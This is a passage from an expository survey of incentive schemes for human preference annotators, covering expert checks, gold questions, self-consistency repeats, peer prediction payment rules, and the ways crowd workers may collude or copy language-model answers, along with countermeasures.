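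The estimates in the paper are similar. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, because many of the comparisons are close calls. The fourth dataset has clearer answers and needs far fewer. When each annotator needs hundreds of checks, the vendor might as well hire an expert to do the labeling. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that if an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them.

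They propose a self-consistency check instead, in which annotators see some comparisons twice without being told. The formula is the same, but c now depends on how often a fully attentive annotator repeats their own answer. If a fully attentive annotator does so 99% of the time, as in the paper's main simulations of pay, one who attends to 80% of the comparisons does so 89% of the time. About 35 repeats are then enough to distinguish the two annotators. The check needs no expert, and an annotator with unusual tastes can pass it.

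Repeats are more informative than expert checks only if careful annotators agree with themselves more often than they agree with the expert, which isn't certain. The ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time overall. If those people were fully attentive, the vendor would need about 1,100 repeats. People who pick the better response 80% of the time and make fresh mistakes each time would also be expected to agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So repeats work better than expert checks if annotators disagree with experts because they have different but stable tastes, and worse if they disagree because of random errors.

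The model also assumes that inattentive annotators answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either one never contradicts themselves, so a consistency bonus would pay them in full.

### Threshold and linear bonuses

The vendor must still convert the pass rate on these checks into pay. A linear bonus rises steadily with the pass rate, while a threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone who reaches a set pass rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company observes attention directly and pays a fixed wage for the level it wants. Real bonuses fall short of this ideal because noisy checks make pay unpredictable, and annotators who dislike risk want compensation for that. If annotators cared only about average pay, a linear bonus would have no shortfall, however few checks the company made. The shortfall is roughly proportional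 to the variance of pay.

With a linear bonus, pay depends on the average result of n checks. The variance of that average falls as 1/n, so the shortfall does too.

With a threshold bonus, the annotator's response to the checks matters more. Extra attention raises the chance of a bonus mainly when the expected pass rate is near the threshold. This marginal gain, plotted against attention, is a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√n and whose height grows as √n. The annotator keeps adding attention past the threshold until the marginal gain falls to the marginal cost of attention. Since that cost doesn't grow with n, the annotator stops where the curve is down to about 1/√n of its peak, which is about √(log n) standard deviations past the threshold. At that point, the chance of missing the bonus is proportional to 1/√(n log n), and so are the variance of pay and the shortfall.

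When more checks make scores more precise, annotators cut their safety margin. If they kept their attention fixed, more checks would make an undeserved failure exponentially rarer. Frick and colleagues proved earlier that threshold bonuses achieve the exponential rate when people can choose only among a few levels of effort. But attention can vary continuously, and for that case Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no bonus of any shape improves on the 1/n rate.

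Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 comparisons a week, and attending to 90% of them costs $180 in effort, or 20 cents each. Attention gets harder to sustain, so the next percentage point would cost about $4. The vendor uses expert checks with c = 0.6. A linear bonus of $13.33 for each percentage point of the pass rate makes attending to 90% the annotator's best choice. A threshold bonus of $240 for passing 73 out of 100 checks, or 295 out of 400, does the same.

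| Checks per week | Linear bonus: standard deviation of weekly pay | Threshold bonus: chance of missing it | Threshold bonus: standard deviation of weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $56 | 15% | $86 |
| 400 | $28 | 6% | $56 |

Quadrupling the checks cuts the variance of pay by three quarters under the linear bonus but by only 57% under the threshold bonus.

The kind of check also matters. In the theorems, the information in one check is c² / (1 − c²η²), and under a linear bonus the shortfall is inversely proportional to that information. In this example, one repeat gives as much information as eight or nine expert checks if careful annotators are 99% consistent, but at 68% consistency it takes three or four repeats to match one expert check.

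The linear bonus is more expensive. If it starts at the 50% pass rate of a coin-flipper, it pays an average of $360 a week, compared with $204 for the threshold bonus, and the vendor would have to recover the difference through a lower base wage. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a threshold also gives the company clearer control over effort. If staying attentive takes the annotator 10% more effort than the vendor believed, attention falls to 82% under the linear bonus but only to 89% under the threshold bonus, because the required score stays the same. But the threshold bonus fails more abruptly. If staying attentive takes 25% more effort, attention falls to 72% under the linear bonus, while under the threshold bonus the annotator stops trying because the $240 no longer makes up for the effort of reaching the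 required score.

### Choosing gold questions

One expert answer to a gold question can check every annotator, so gold questions are cheaper than having experts redo each person's work. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because on an evenly split question a careful annotator looks the same as someone answering at random. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, or annotators can recognize it and answer only the gold questions carefully.

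They suggest finding such questions cheaply by picking the comparisons an existing reward model is most certain about, then having experts remove the unsuitable ones. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference for more than 90% of the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions.

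They tested the second criterion with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction identifying them as attention checks and specifying which response to select. The table gives accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons.

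| Type of gold question | Annotators who passed both | Annotators who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. Their result supports this only weakly, because the two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than one standard error even if half the annotators in each group passed. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it shows which annotators were more accurate but not whether the money made anyone more careful. With only two gold questions, someone guessing at random earns the bonus a quarter of the time.

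### Two models of unequal quality

A vendor can also check attention without any expert answers or repeats. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose this for chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses to their own question and click on the one they prefer. If a stronger model writes one response and a weaker model writes the other, attentive users should favor the stronger model more often. The chance that a user picks its response is

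1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick it. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times out of 50, and someone who attends a fifth of the time picks it about 27 times.

The requester has to know μ, because clicks alone can't identify it. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ.

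They tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin flips decided the rest. They then used DPO to train a language model on data from all users, from the 80% who seemed most attentive, or from users selected by their true attentiveness. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model (μ) | All users | Users who seemed attentive | Users selected by true attentiveness |
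|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, the check can't work, and filtering brought no improvement. A very large gap in quality makes inattention easy to detect, but Cai and Li warn that responses from a much weaker model can make poor training data, so they favor a moderate gap.

The simulated users all had the same tastes, unlike real people. Someone who prefers the weaker model's brief answers would look inattentive, and so would someone who asks questions easy enough for both models. Cai and Li suggest that platforms could award credits or badges for attentive feedback. But tying rewards to the check gives users a reason to learn the stronger model's style and pick whichever answer has it.

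Expert checks, repeats, gold questions and the model-gap check all test which response a person chose, so they can miss a careful annotator who misstates their confidence. Scoring confidence on gold questions can expose someone who is usually 75% sure and reports 95%, but not if the vendor uses only questions with obvious answers, because 95% is about right for those. To test calibration, the vendor needs questions that are hard for the annotator but whose answers the expert is certain of, such as a pair where one response contains a factual error that takes some searching to find.

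### How well peer scores track quality

Peer scores can use every comparison that two annotators share, so they draw on far more data than a handful of checks. But each agreement or disagreement carries little information. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several peer prediction rules on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Correlated agreement gave less variable rewards than the other rules. But under every rule, students gained relatively little from making an effort, because peers often disagreed. Annotators judging close comparisons would have the same problem.

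In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) ask whether payments can measure the quality of each person's reports, a property they call measurement integrity. It comes in degrees: payments might only separate people who are better than the median from those who are worse, or they might rank everyone, or show how much better one person is than another. A threshold bonus needs only the first, as long as the threshold is in the right place. A linear bonus needs the last, since it pays in proportion to differences in score.

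The property matters because people judge the pay they actually got. A student who deserves a B would not consider an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F equivalent. In experiments with simulated students and with real peer grades from four semesters, Burrell and Schoenebeck found that most published peer prediction rules measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines. The rules that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some rules in both respects and produced the best compromises between them. A vendor could do something similar by estimating each annotator's accuracy from all the data before calculating pay, though the estimates would depend on the model being right.

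Some researchers hold that no peer score can be fair. Goel and Faltings define pay as fair if its average depends only on a person's own accuracy, not on how well colleagues work. Burrell and Schoenebeck reject this definition because some rules did pay good graders reliably in their experiments. An annotator with a careless peer may still think peer scores are unfair.

### When pay isn't proportional to the score

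Most peer prediction theorems establish that honesty earns the highest average score. This protects honest annotators only if pay is proportional to the score and each extra dollar is worth the same to them. Vendors may instead give a bonus to the top quarter of annotators or dismiss those with low scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that familiar scoring rules can favor dishonesty under such schemes.

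Suppose a vendor dismisses anyone with a negative score under the bonus-penalty rule, and each of the peer's answers counts equally often toward the bonus and the penalty. An annotator who always answers A scores exactly zero, because every match that earns a bonus also incurs a penalty. A careful annotator scores below zero in about one in five batches of fifty comparisons. An annotator who mainly wants to keep the job is therefore safer always answering A without reading. Zhang and colleagues prove this for only two comparisons, but it evidently holds for many more.

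A high cutoff can instead tempt annotators to gamble. The peer truth serum, one of the rules they examine, pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the example with the newer and older models, matching a peer on A pays 1.54 points and matching on B pays 2.86. An honest annotator gets the higher payment on 16% of comparisons and averages 1.18 points. One who always answers B gets it on 35% but averages only 1 point. If the vendor paid a bonus only for the highest possible score on a single comparison, always answering B would earn it more often than honesty. Averaging over fifty comparisons removes most of this temptation, and always answering B would then help only if the cutoff were so high that hardly any honest annotator could reach it.

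Zhang and colleagues call a rule stochastically dominant-truthful if honesty gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any given score when others are honest. Honesty is then the best strategy wherever the vendor sets the cutoff. The Kendall tau payment for rankings has this property under its own assumptions.

Any truthful rule with bounded scores can gain the property if the score sets the chance of winning a single prize, much as in the binarized scoring rule. However, this makes pay depend more on luck. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with sensitivity, defined as the change in expected score with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. For plain agreement over fifty comparisons, a single lottery divides sensitivity by √50, or about seven. Splitting the comparisons into K groups and holding a lottery for each recovers part of the loss, making sensitivity √K times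 what it is with a single lottery.

Enforced agreement is a payment rule that needs no lottery when there are two possible answers. The vendor decides in advance how many times each answer will count, for example 25 As and 25 Bs. If an annotator answers A 30 times, the vendor changes five of those As, chosen at random, to Bs before scoring, then pays for agreement with a peer. Favoring the popular answer doesn't help, because the vendor changes the surplus back. Honest answers give the annotator the best chance of reaching any given score, as long as a peer is more likely to choose A when the annotator prefers A than when the annotator prefers B. This guarantee fails with more than two answers, so the rule suits a choice between two answers but not a graded scale.

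In a simulation with 50 annotators, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus achieved a given level of effort for less money than any truthful rule with linear pay. The savings grew with the level of effort. The apparent conflict with the finding that linear bonuses are better comes from the different costs included in the two papers. Zhang and colleagues' simulated annotators care only about average pay and can't receive a negative payment. Variation in pay therefore adds nothing to the vendor's costs, while paying for points that even a careless annotator would earn adds a lot. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk and that the base wage can adjust. The $240 threshold bonus above shows both effects, since it varied more than the linear bonus but cost less on average.

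### The fewest comparisons a peer score can use

Aznag and colleagues show that if the number of shared comparisons is fixed in advance, a peer score needs at least four to ensure that distorting answers never raises average pay, whatever the statistical relation between the two annotators. With three or fewer, the only rule that meets this requirement pays everyone nothing. With four or five comparisons and two possible answers, the determinant payment is the only rule that meets it, apart from rescaled versions. With six, other rules become possible. The bonus-penalty rule can use fewer comparisons because it relies on honest annotators tending to agree.

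They also make the determinant payment less noisy by averaging it over all possible orders of the comparisons. This removes the luck of which comparisons land in which of the original payment's two groups, and gives the lowest variance of any version with the same number of comparisons. With four comparisons, two annotators earn 8/3 if they agree on A twice and on B twice, or if they disagree on all four, twice in each direction. They lose 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and otherwise earn nothing.

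In the example with the newer and older models, averaging nearly halves the variance, but the payment still has a mean of 0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Even with fifty comparisons, the standard deviation is about twice the mean, whereas under the bonus-penalty rule the two are roughly equal. The payment is noisier because its guarantee doesn't assume that annotators tend to agree.

A vendor can save some work by stopping as soon as the payment is settled. If the first three pairs of answers are identical, the four-comparison payment will be zero whatever happens next. But more flexible stopping rules can be exploited. Under the fast version of the quadratic payment, the vendor sometimes keeps asking questions until an annotator repeats their first answer, and pays more the longer this takes. An annotator who notices can raise their pay by avoiding that answer for as long as they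 are willing to continue.

### A budget for fifty annotators

Suppose a vendor can afford 2,500 judgments, fifty from each of fifty annotators. Reading a comparison properly costs an annotator 20 cents of effort, so a bonus has to pay careful annotators at least $10 more, on average, than coin-flippers. Each linear bonus in the table is scaled to meet this target exactly. Careful annotators are right on 95% of gold questions and match the expert on 80% of ordinary comparisons. The peer scores use the example with the newer and older models. Each penalty is averaged over all the peer's other answers instead of being based on just one, which lowers the standard deviation of the score from about 0.09 to 0.07 without collecting more judgments.

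| Basis for the bonus | Different comparisons labeled | Standard deviation of a careful annotator's bonus | Chance that a coin-flipper earns as much or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gold questions | 2,250 | $2.20 | 7% |
| 5 expert checks | 2,500 | $6.00 | 24% |
| 5 repeats, careful annotators 99% consistent | 2,250 | $0.90 | 4% |
| 5 repeats, careful annotators 68% consistent | 2,250 | $11.60 | 39% |
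| Peer score, 2 annotators per comparison | 1,250 | $8.20 | 20% |
| Peer score, 5 annotators per comparison | 500 | $4.90 | 8% |

Checking one judgment in ten with good gold questions produces fairer bonuses than having five people judge everything, and gives the vendor more than four times as many labeled comparisons. The gold questions require 250 expert judgments, which the table doesn't count. Peer scores make the most sense where the vendor wants several judgments per comparison anyway, for instance to estimate the population share, or where no expert can supply gold answers.

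With two annotators per comparison, the highest and lowest bonuses among fifty equally careful people would typically differ by about $37, which few of them would think fair. The cheapest remedy is to calculate the bonus over more comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, the bonus has to pay careful annotators $200 more than coin-flippers, but its standard deviation grows only to about $37, so a coin-flipper almost never earns more than a careful annotator. The vendor could pay a steady wage every week and settle the bonus once a month.

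Partial inattention is much harder to reflect in pay. An annotator who attends to 80% of the comparisons earns only $2 less per batch of fifty than one who attends to them all. The chance that the less attentive annotator scores higher falls to 10% only after about 2,800 comparisons with two annotators per comparison, or about 1,000 with five.

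## Collusion and copied answers

The peer scores in the last example depend on the other annotators being careful and honest. Annotators can instead settle on answers unrelated to quality, and a rule that only compares their reports with each other may pay them well for it. They can do this by agreement, or by asking the same language model without ever communicating with each other.

### Why uninformative equilibria remain

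Pay depends only on the annotators' reports. If all the other annotators ignore the responses, reading the responses can't help an annotator predict the others' reports. The best report is then the same whatever the annotator thinks of the responses, so reading them is wasted effort.

When nobody's private view matters, people are playing a game in which they only choose reports. John Nash proved that any such game with finitely many players and possible reports has an equilibrium, though people may have to choose at random. This is also an uninformative equilibrium of the payment rule, which is why peer prediction always has at least one, as Waggoner and Chen showed in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*.

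Annotators could also all read carefully and then report the opposite of what they think. This doesn't change which annotators agree with each other, so a rule that treats the labels alike pays them the same as honest annotators. This is mostly a theoretical worry when the choice is between A and B, because reversing every answer takes as much work as honesty and a few gold questions would expose it.

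### A game about candy

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested which equilibrium people choose when money is at stake. Workers on Mechanical Turk played the part of children on Halloween. The house they visited was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the candies were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid players according to a table they could all see.

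A player's candy is a signal about what the others have. A player with M&M's should think another player has M&M's with probability 0.59, while a player with a gummy bear should put that probability at 0.34. The payment tables followed a rule by Jurca and Faltings that includes Miller and colleagues' original method as a special case. In every table, honesty paid best if everyone else was honest. Players stayed in the same group for 20 rounds, or 30 in treatment 4. They couldn't talk but saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each earned a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

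In treatments 1 and 2, groups had three players, and each payment depended on the claim of one other player.

| Player's claim | Other player's claim | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bear | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bear | M&M's | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bear | Gummy bear | $1.20 | $1.50 |

An honest group averages 91 cents a round in treatment 1, while a group that always claims M&M's gets $1.50. In treatment 2, both candies paid the same, in the hope that players who couldn't talk to each other wouldn't know which one to settle on.

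In treatments 3 and 4, groups had four players, and each payment depended on how many of the other three claimed M&M's.

| Others claiming M&M's | Treatment 3, claim M&M's | Treatment 3, claim gummy bear | Treatment 4, claim M&M's | Treatment 4, claim gummy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
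| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

Treatment 3 has no equilibrium in which all four players always make the same claim, because any one of them could then raise their pay from 80 to 90 cents by switching. But in one equilibrium, three players always claim one candy and the fourth always claims the other. In another, everyone names the candy they didn't get, which pays the same as honesty. In Treatment 4, it is an equilibrium for all four players to always make the same claim, but this pays them only 15 cents, compared with 50 cents for honesty.

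| Treatment | Expected pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | Games that ended with fixed claims | Games that ended honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.13 | 46%, all M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36%, all gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.87 | under 5%, three against one | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.57 | under 2%, all M&M's | none |

In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to them during the game. In treatment 2, players settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and their exit survey answers showed they did so deliberately.

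Treatments 3 and 4 discouraged people from always making the same claim, but did not make them honest. More than half of the players in treatment 3 used a strategy close to random. In treatment 4, about a quarter were always claiming M&M's by the end, although few groups managed to do so together.

Another 411 people played alone and earned 90 cents a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with about 15% of players in treatment 1, 20% in treatment 3 and 16% in treatment 4. Comparing individuals is fairer than comparing games, because a game counts as honest only if every player is honest. If two thirds of people were honest independently of each other, only about 30% of three-player games and 20% of four-player games would count as honest.

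Treatment 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its payment table gave some players little reason to be honest. Even if everyone else was honest, a player with a gummy bear gained only about 2 cents a round by reporting it honestly. Four players who ignored their candy and each claimed M&M's two thirds of the time would have averaged 59 cents, more than an honest group. So the table made the most obvious uninformative pattern unprofitable, but other uninformative patterns still paid more than honesty.

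### What carries over to annotation

Honesty took the players no effort, since the candy was on the screen. They were also told that a false claim was acceptable. Flat pay would probably do much worse if people had to read two long responses to find out which one they preferred. The effort of reading also makes collusion more attractive, because annotators who agree on an answer in advance don't have to read anything.

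Gao and colleagues point out that their players met the same people in every round, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. They suggest shuffling the groups after each round. They also did not test the later rules that score several comparisons together. Under the bonus-penalty rule, a group that always claimed M&M's would have earned nothing.

The later rules have some theoretical support. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) considers people who gradually shift toward whatever has paid well instead of working out an equilibrium. It proves that they end up telling the truth under correlated agreement, for a broad family of such learning methods. The authors later added a condition to the theorem after a reader found a problem with the convergence claim. Nobody seems to have repeated the candy game with these rules and real people.

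Rules of this kind prevent annotators from gaining only by giving answers that don't vary with the comparison. Annotators could still agree to choose the longer response. If A is longer half the time, their answers always match on the same comparison and match half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5 points per comparison. Careful annotators in the example with the newer and older models average 0.08 points.

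### How many colluders it takes

Random assignment makes collusion harder, because a colluder's peer may not be colluding, but a small group can still profit from it. Suppose fifty annotators work under the bonus-penalty rule at $5 a point, and an honest annotator averages 40 cents for 20 cents' worth of effort. A colluder who always picks the longer response earns nothing against an honest peer and $2.50 against another colluder. With four colluders, each would do slightly better by working honestly. With five, each averages 20 cents for no effort, compared with about 17 cents after effort for working honestly.

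Crowd workers talk to each other enough to organize collusion. Gray, Suri and colleagues, in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, found through interviews and fieldwork that workers help each other handle paperwork, find well-paid tasks and avoid bad employers. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, then mapped these contacts on Mechanical Turk. They paid 10,354 workers a dollar each to choose a nickname, exchange it with workers they knew, and add those people to a shared map. The participants were nearly the whole active workforce at the time.

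Only 1,389 workers, or 13.4%, reported or received a connection, and half of these had two or fewer. But 994 of them belonged to a single linked group, and one person had 321 contacts. The map probably omits many real connections, because workers had to swap nicknames to record one. It also leaves out workers who read forums without talking to anyone, and 59% of the workers surveyed used at least one forum. A single post explaining that "pick the longer one" pays well could reach far more than five annotators.

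Annotators can discuss their work without colluding. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), workers who could discuss a task with a partner did significantly better work than those who worked alone. A vendor that banned all discussion would lose this benefit and would still struggle to stop annotators from talking elsewhere. A vendor could instead let annotators discuss the guidelines and past comparisons, but not the comparisons they are currently judging.

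### Crowds with some hostile members

Some annotators may want to sabotage the data or steer the model, and a bonus won't influence those who do. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) ask whether a payment rule can keep the others honest. In their model, a fraction α of the annotators see their own signals, coordinate with each other and report whatever they like. Everyone else wants to earn as much as possible.

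Their simplest rule pays each annotator according to how strongly their reports are related to those of a randomly chosen peer. With n annotators and many comparisons, the hostile group can distort the guarantee by up to about

4α × (1 + 1/(n − 1))

With one hostile annotator among fifty, this comes to just under 0.082. Honest annotators in the example with the newer and older models earn only 0.08, so one hostile annotator is enough to void the guarantee. This is a worst case, and one hostile annotator would usually do much less harm.

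A more elaborate rule first estimates the relationship between honest reports, using a statistical method that resists corrupted batches of data. The distortion shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. But the proof holds only if at most one annotator in 900 is hostile, so a workforce of fifty could include none. Better statistical methods would automatically improve the rule. Schoenebeck and colleagues tested neither rule on people, and both protect only the other annotators' incentives, leaving the saboteurs' labels in the data.

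A weaker guarantee can tolerate many more hostile people. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) concerns people who submit trained classifiers instead of labels, but its calculation also works for choices between A and B. Let e be the sum of an honest peer's two error rates, and e* the lowest sum anyone could achieve. Honesty remains an annotator's best choice under correlated agreement if

(1 − α) × (1 − e) > α × (1 − e*)

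The left side is the information that honest peers supply, and the right side is the most that hostile peers can cancel by reversing accurate answers. If honest annotators are wrong 25% of the time in each direction and the best possible judge is wrong 5% of the time, honesty remains an equilibrium until 36% of peers are hostile. The guarantee doesn't rule out another equilibrium in which the non-hostile annotators collude and earn more.

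### Expert checks with and without peer scores

A requester who can check some comparisons against an expert can either score the rest against other annotators' answers or pay a flat rate for them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer scoring is worse than the flat rate, even though it appears to add an incentive at no extra cost.

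Their argument starts with signals that take little effort to observe, such as length or formatting. Payments depend only on what annotators report, so they are the same whether those reports reflect quality or length. If length produces a pattern of agreement at least as strong as quality does, a group that reports length earns at least as much and saves the effort of reading. Any rule that works without knowing how signals are distributed therefore has some settings in which every annotator prefers the uninformative equilibrium. Proofs that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, rule this out by assuming that annotators see only the signal the requester wants.

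Suppose the requester pays $6.67 for matching the expert on a checked comparison, and reading raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.8. Reading then raises expected pay by $2 on each checked comparison. If the expert checks one comparison in ten at random and the rest earn a flat rate, the average gain from reading is 20 cents per comparison, which covers the effort. The gain is the same whatever the other annotators do.

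Suppose the requester also scores the unchecked comparisons by the bonus-penalty rule at $2.50 a point, and all the annotators always pick the longer response. Each earns $1.25 on every unchecked comparison. An annotator who starts reading and answering honestly loses that money, so the checks have to make up for it as well as for the effort. The expert would have to check about 45% of comparisons before an annotator would switch to honest answers. An honest group would earn more than the colluding one, after effort, only if the expert checked at least 41%.

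Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone takes at least as many expert checks with peer scores as with flat pay. This holds for all the peer prediction rules they examined that need no prior knowledge of the signals. They also report that a grading system that combined flat credit with spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

The theorem holds peer scores to a demanding standard, because honesty has to earn annotators more than any other strategy they could coordinate on. Peer scores may need fewer checks if annotators can't coordinate, or if they start out honest and never look for a better strategy. The theorem also leaves out the cost of the payments, because the researchers had grades and points in mind. And it doesn't help a requester who has no trusted judge, as when the task is to compare two poems.

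De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a way to combine instructor checks with peer comparison that rules out uninformative equilibria. They arrange students in a tree. Instructors check the students at the top, and each student below is scored against someone in the layer above. Honesty at the top makes honesty the best choice in the next layer, and so on down. For annotation, a vendor could check a few senior annotators closely and score everyone else against them. The proof requires people to know which layer they are in, so the senior annotators would know they are subject to checks.

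### A shared answer that needs no agreement

Language models remove the hardest part of collusion, which is agreeing on what to report. Two annotators who have never met can paste the same comparison into the same popular model and get the same answer. Unlike a rule such as picking the longer response, the model is often right, so its answer also matches those of honest peers.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, then used a classifier trained for that task to estimate that 33–46% of the summaries came from a model. The sample was only 46 summaries by 44 people, and the task is tedious for a person but easy for a model.

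More recent evidence suggests that crowd workers commonly use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a model. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the researchers surveyed admitted using a model to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a separate survey in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

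These figures all concern written text, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for choices between A and B. Copying is harder to detect in such choices because researchers most often recognized copied text by its style, and a click on "A much better" has no style. Unusually fast answers are another sign, but an annotator can wait before clicking. Velutharambath and colleagues report that measures like disabling copy and paste or showing the responses as images reduce copying but don't eliminate it.

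### Paying only for what the model doesn't know

A requester can also get answers from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses these answers to adjust correlated agreement, so that the mechanism pays annotators only for agreement that the model's answers can't explain.

1. The requester has a language model judge each comparison and sorts the comparisons by its answer.
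2. Within each group, such as all the comparisons where the model chose A, the requester calculates which pairs of annotator reports occur together more often than chance.
3. An annotator earns a bonus if their report and a peer's on the same comparison form such a pair. They pay a penalty if their report and the peer's report on a different comparison *from the same group* do.
4. The requester averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

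An annotator who copies the model always answers A in the first group and B in the second. This earns nothing because the answer is constant within each group.

For example, suppose A and B are each better half the time, and careful annotators and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The copiers get exactly the same answers as the requester.

| Annotator and peer | Ordinary bonus-penalty score | Score within the model's groups |
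|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One careful, one copying | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, annotators earn as much by copying as by working carefully, even when every peer is honest, but the adjusted rule pays only for careful work.

The adjustment also reduces the pay for careful work, and reduces it further as models improve. In this example, the scale must be $1.74 a point to cover a careful annotator's 20 cents of effort. If the model were right 95% of the time, two careful annotators would earn 0.034 points each, and the scale would have to be $5.85 a point. On comparisons so easy that the model and all careful annotators always get them right, nobody would earn anything for reading them.

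### What the adjustment assumes

In practice, a model may give different answers to the same question, so the requester's copy won't exactly match an annotator's. The strongest guarantee in the paper requires that, once the requester's copy is known, an annotator's copy gives almost no further information about the right answer or about other people's copies. Honesty then pays at least as well, up to a small error, as any way of using the model. The researchers also show that some such assumption is necessary. If a dependence of size d remains between two annotators' copies, the two can in some cases earn at least 8d² more than honest annotators by blending their own views with the model's.

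A weaker assumption is enough to deter what the paper calls naive strategies, in which people judge some comparisons carefully and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, given the requester's copy, two careful annotators' answers are more closely related than the answers of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful annotator.

Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions on two datasets. One contains 3,459 social media comments that people had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contains 10,461 comparisons of responses, which two ordinary annotators and two experts graded on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral) answered the same questions three times each.

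The strong assumption failed because copies from the same model remained related after the adjustment. The modest assumption generally held if the requester used the same model as the copiers, except with GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two GPT-4 copies had an adjusted score of 0.256, while two human annotators had 0.225. This case matters most here because it involves the strongest of the five models and graded comparisons of responses. All five models are now old, and current ones may more closely resemble each other or careful people.

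The researchers then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a real annotator outscored a simulated cheater on the preference data. It compares the adjusted rule with ordinary correlated agreement and with Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method, which estimates each person's error rates from everyone's answers.

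| Model the cheaters copied | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Mistral | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemma | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Phi | 82% | 97% | 93% |

The adjusted rule was far better than the old method at catching annotators who copied GPT-4, but the old method did as well or slightly better when they copied weaker models. Weaker models' answers probably differ enough from people's to stand out without any adjustment. On the three judgements of social media comments, the adjusted rule was best or tied for best in 13 of 15 cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend it mainly because it never did very badly, whereas each of the other methods sometimes ranked cheaters above real annotators.

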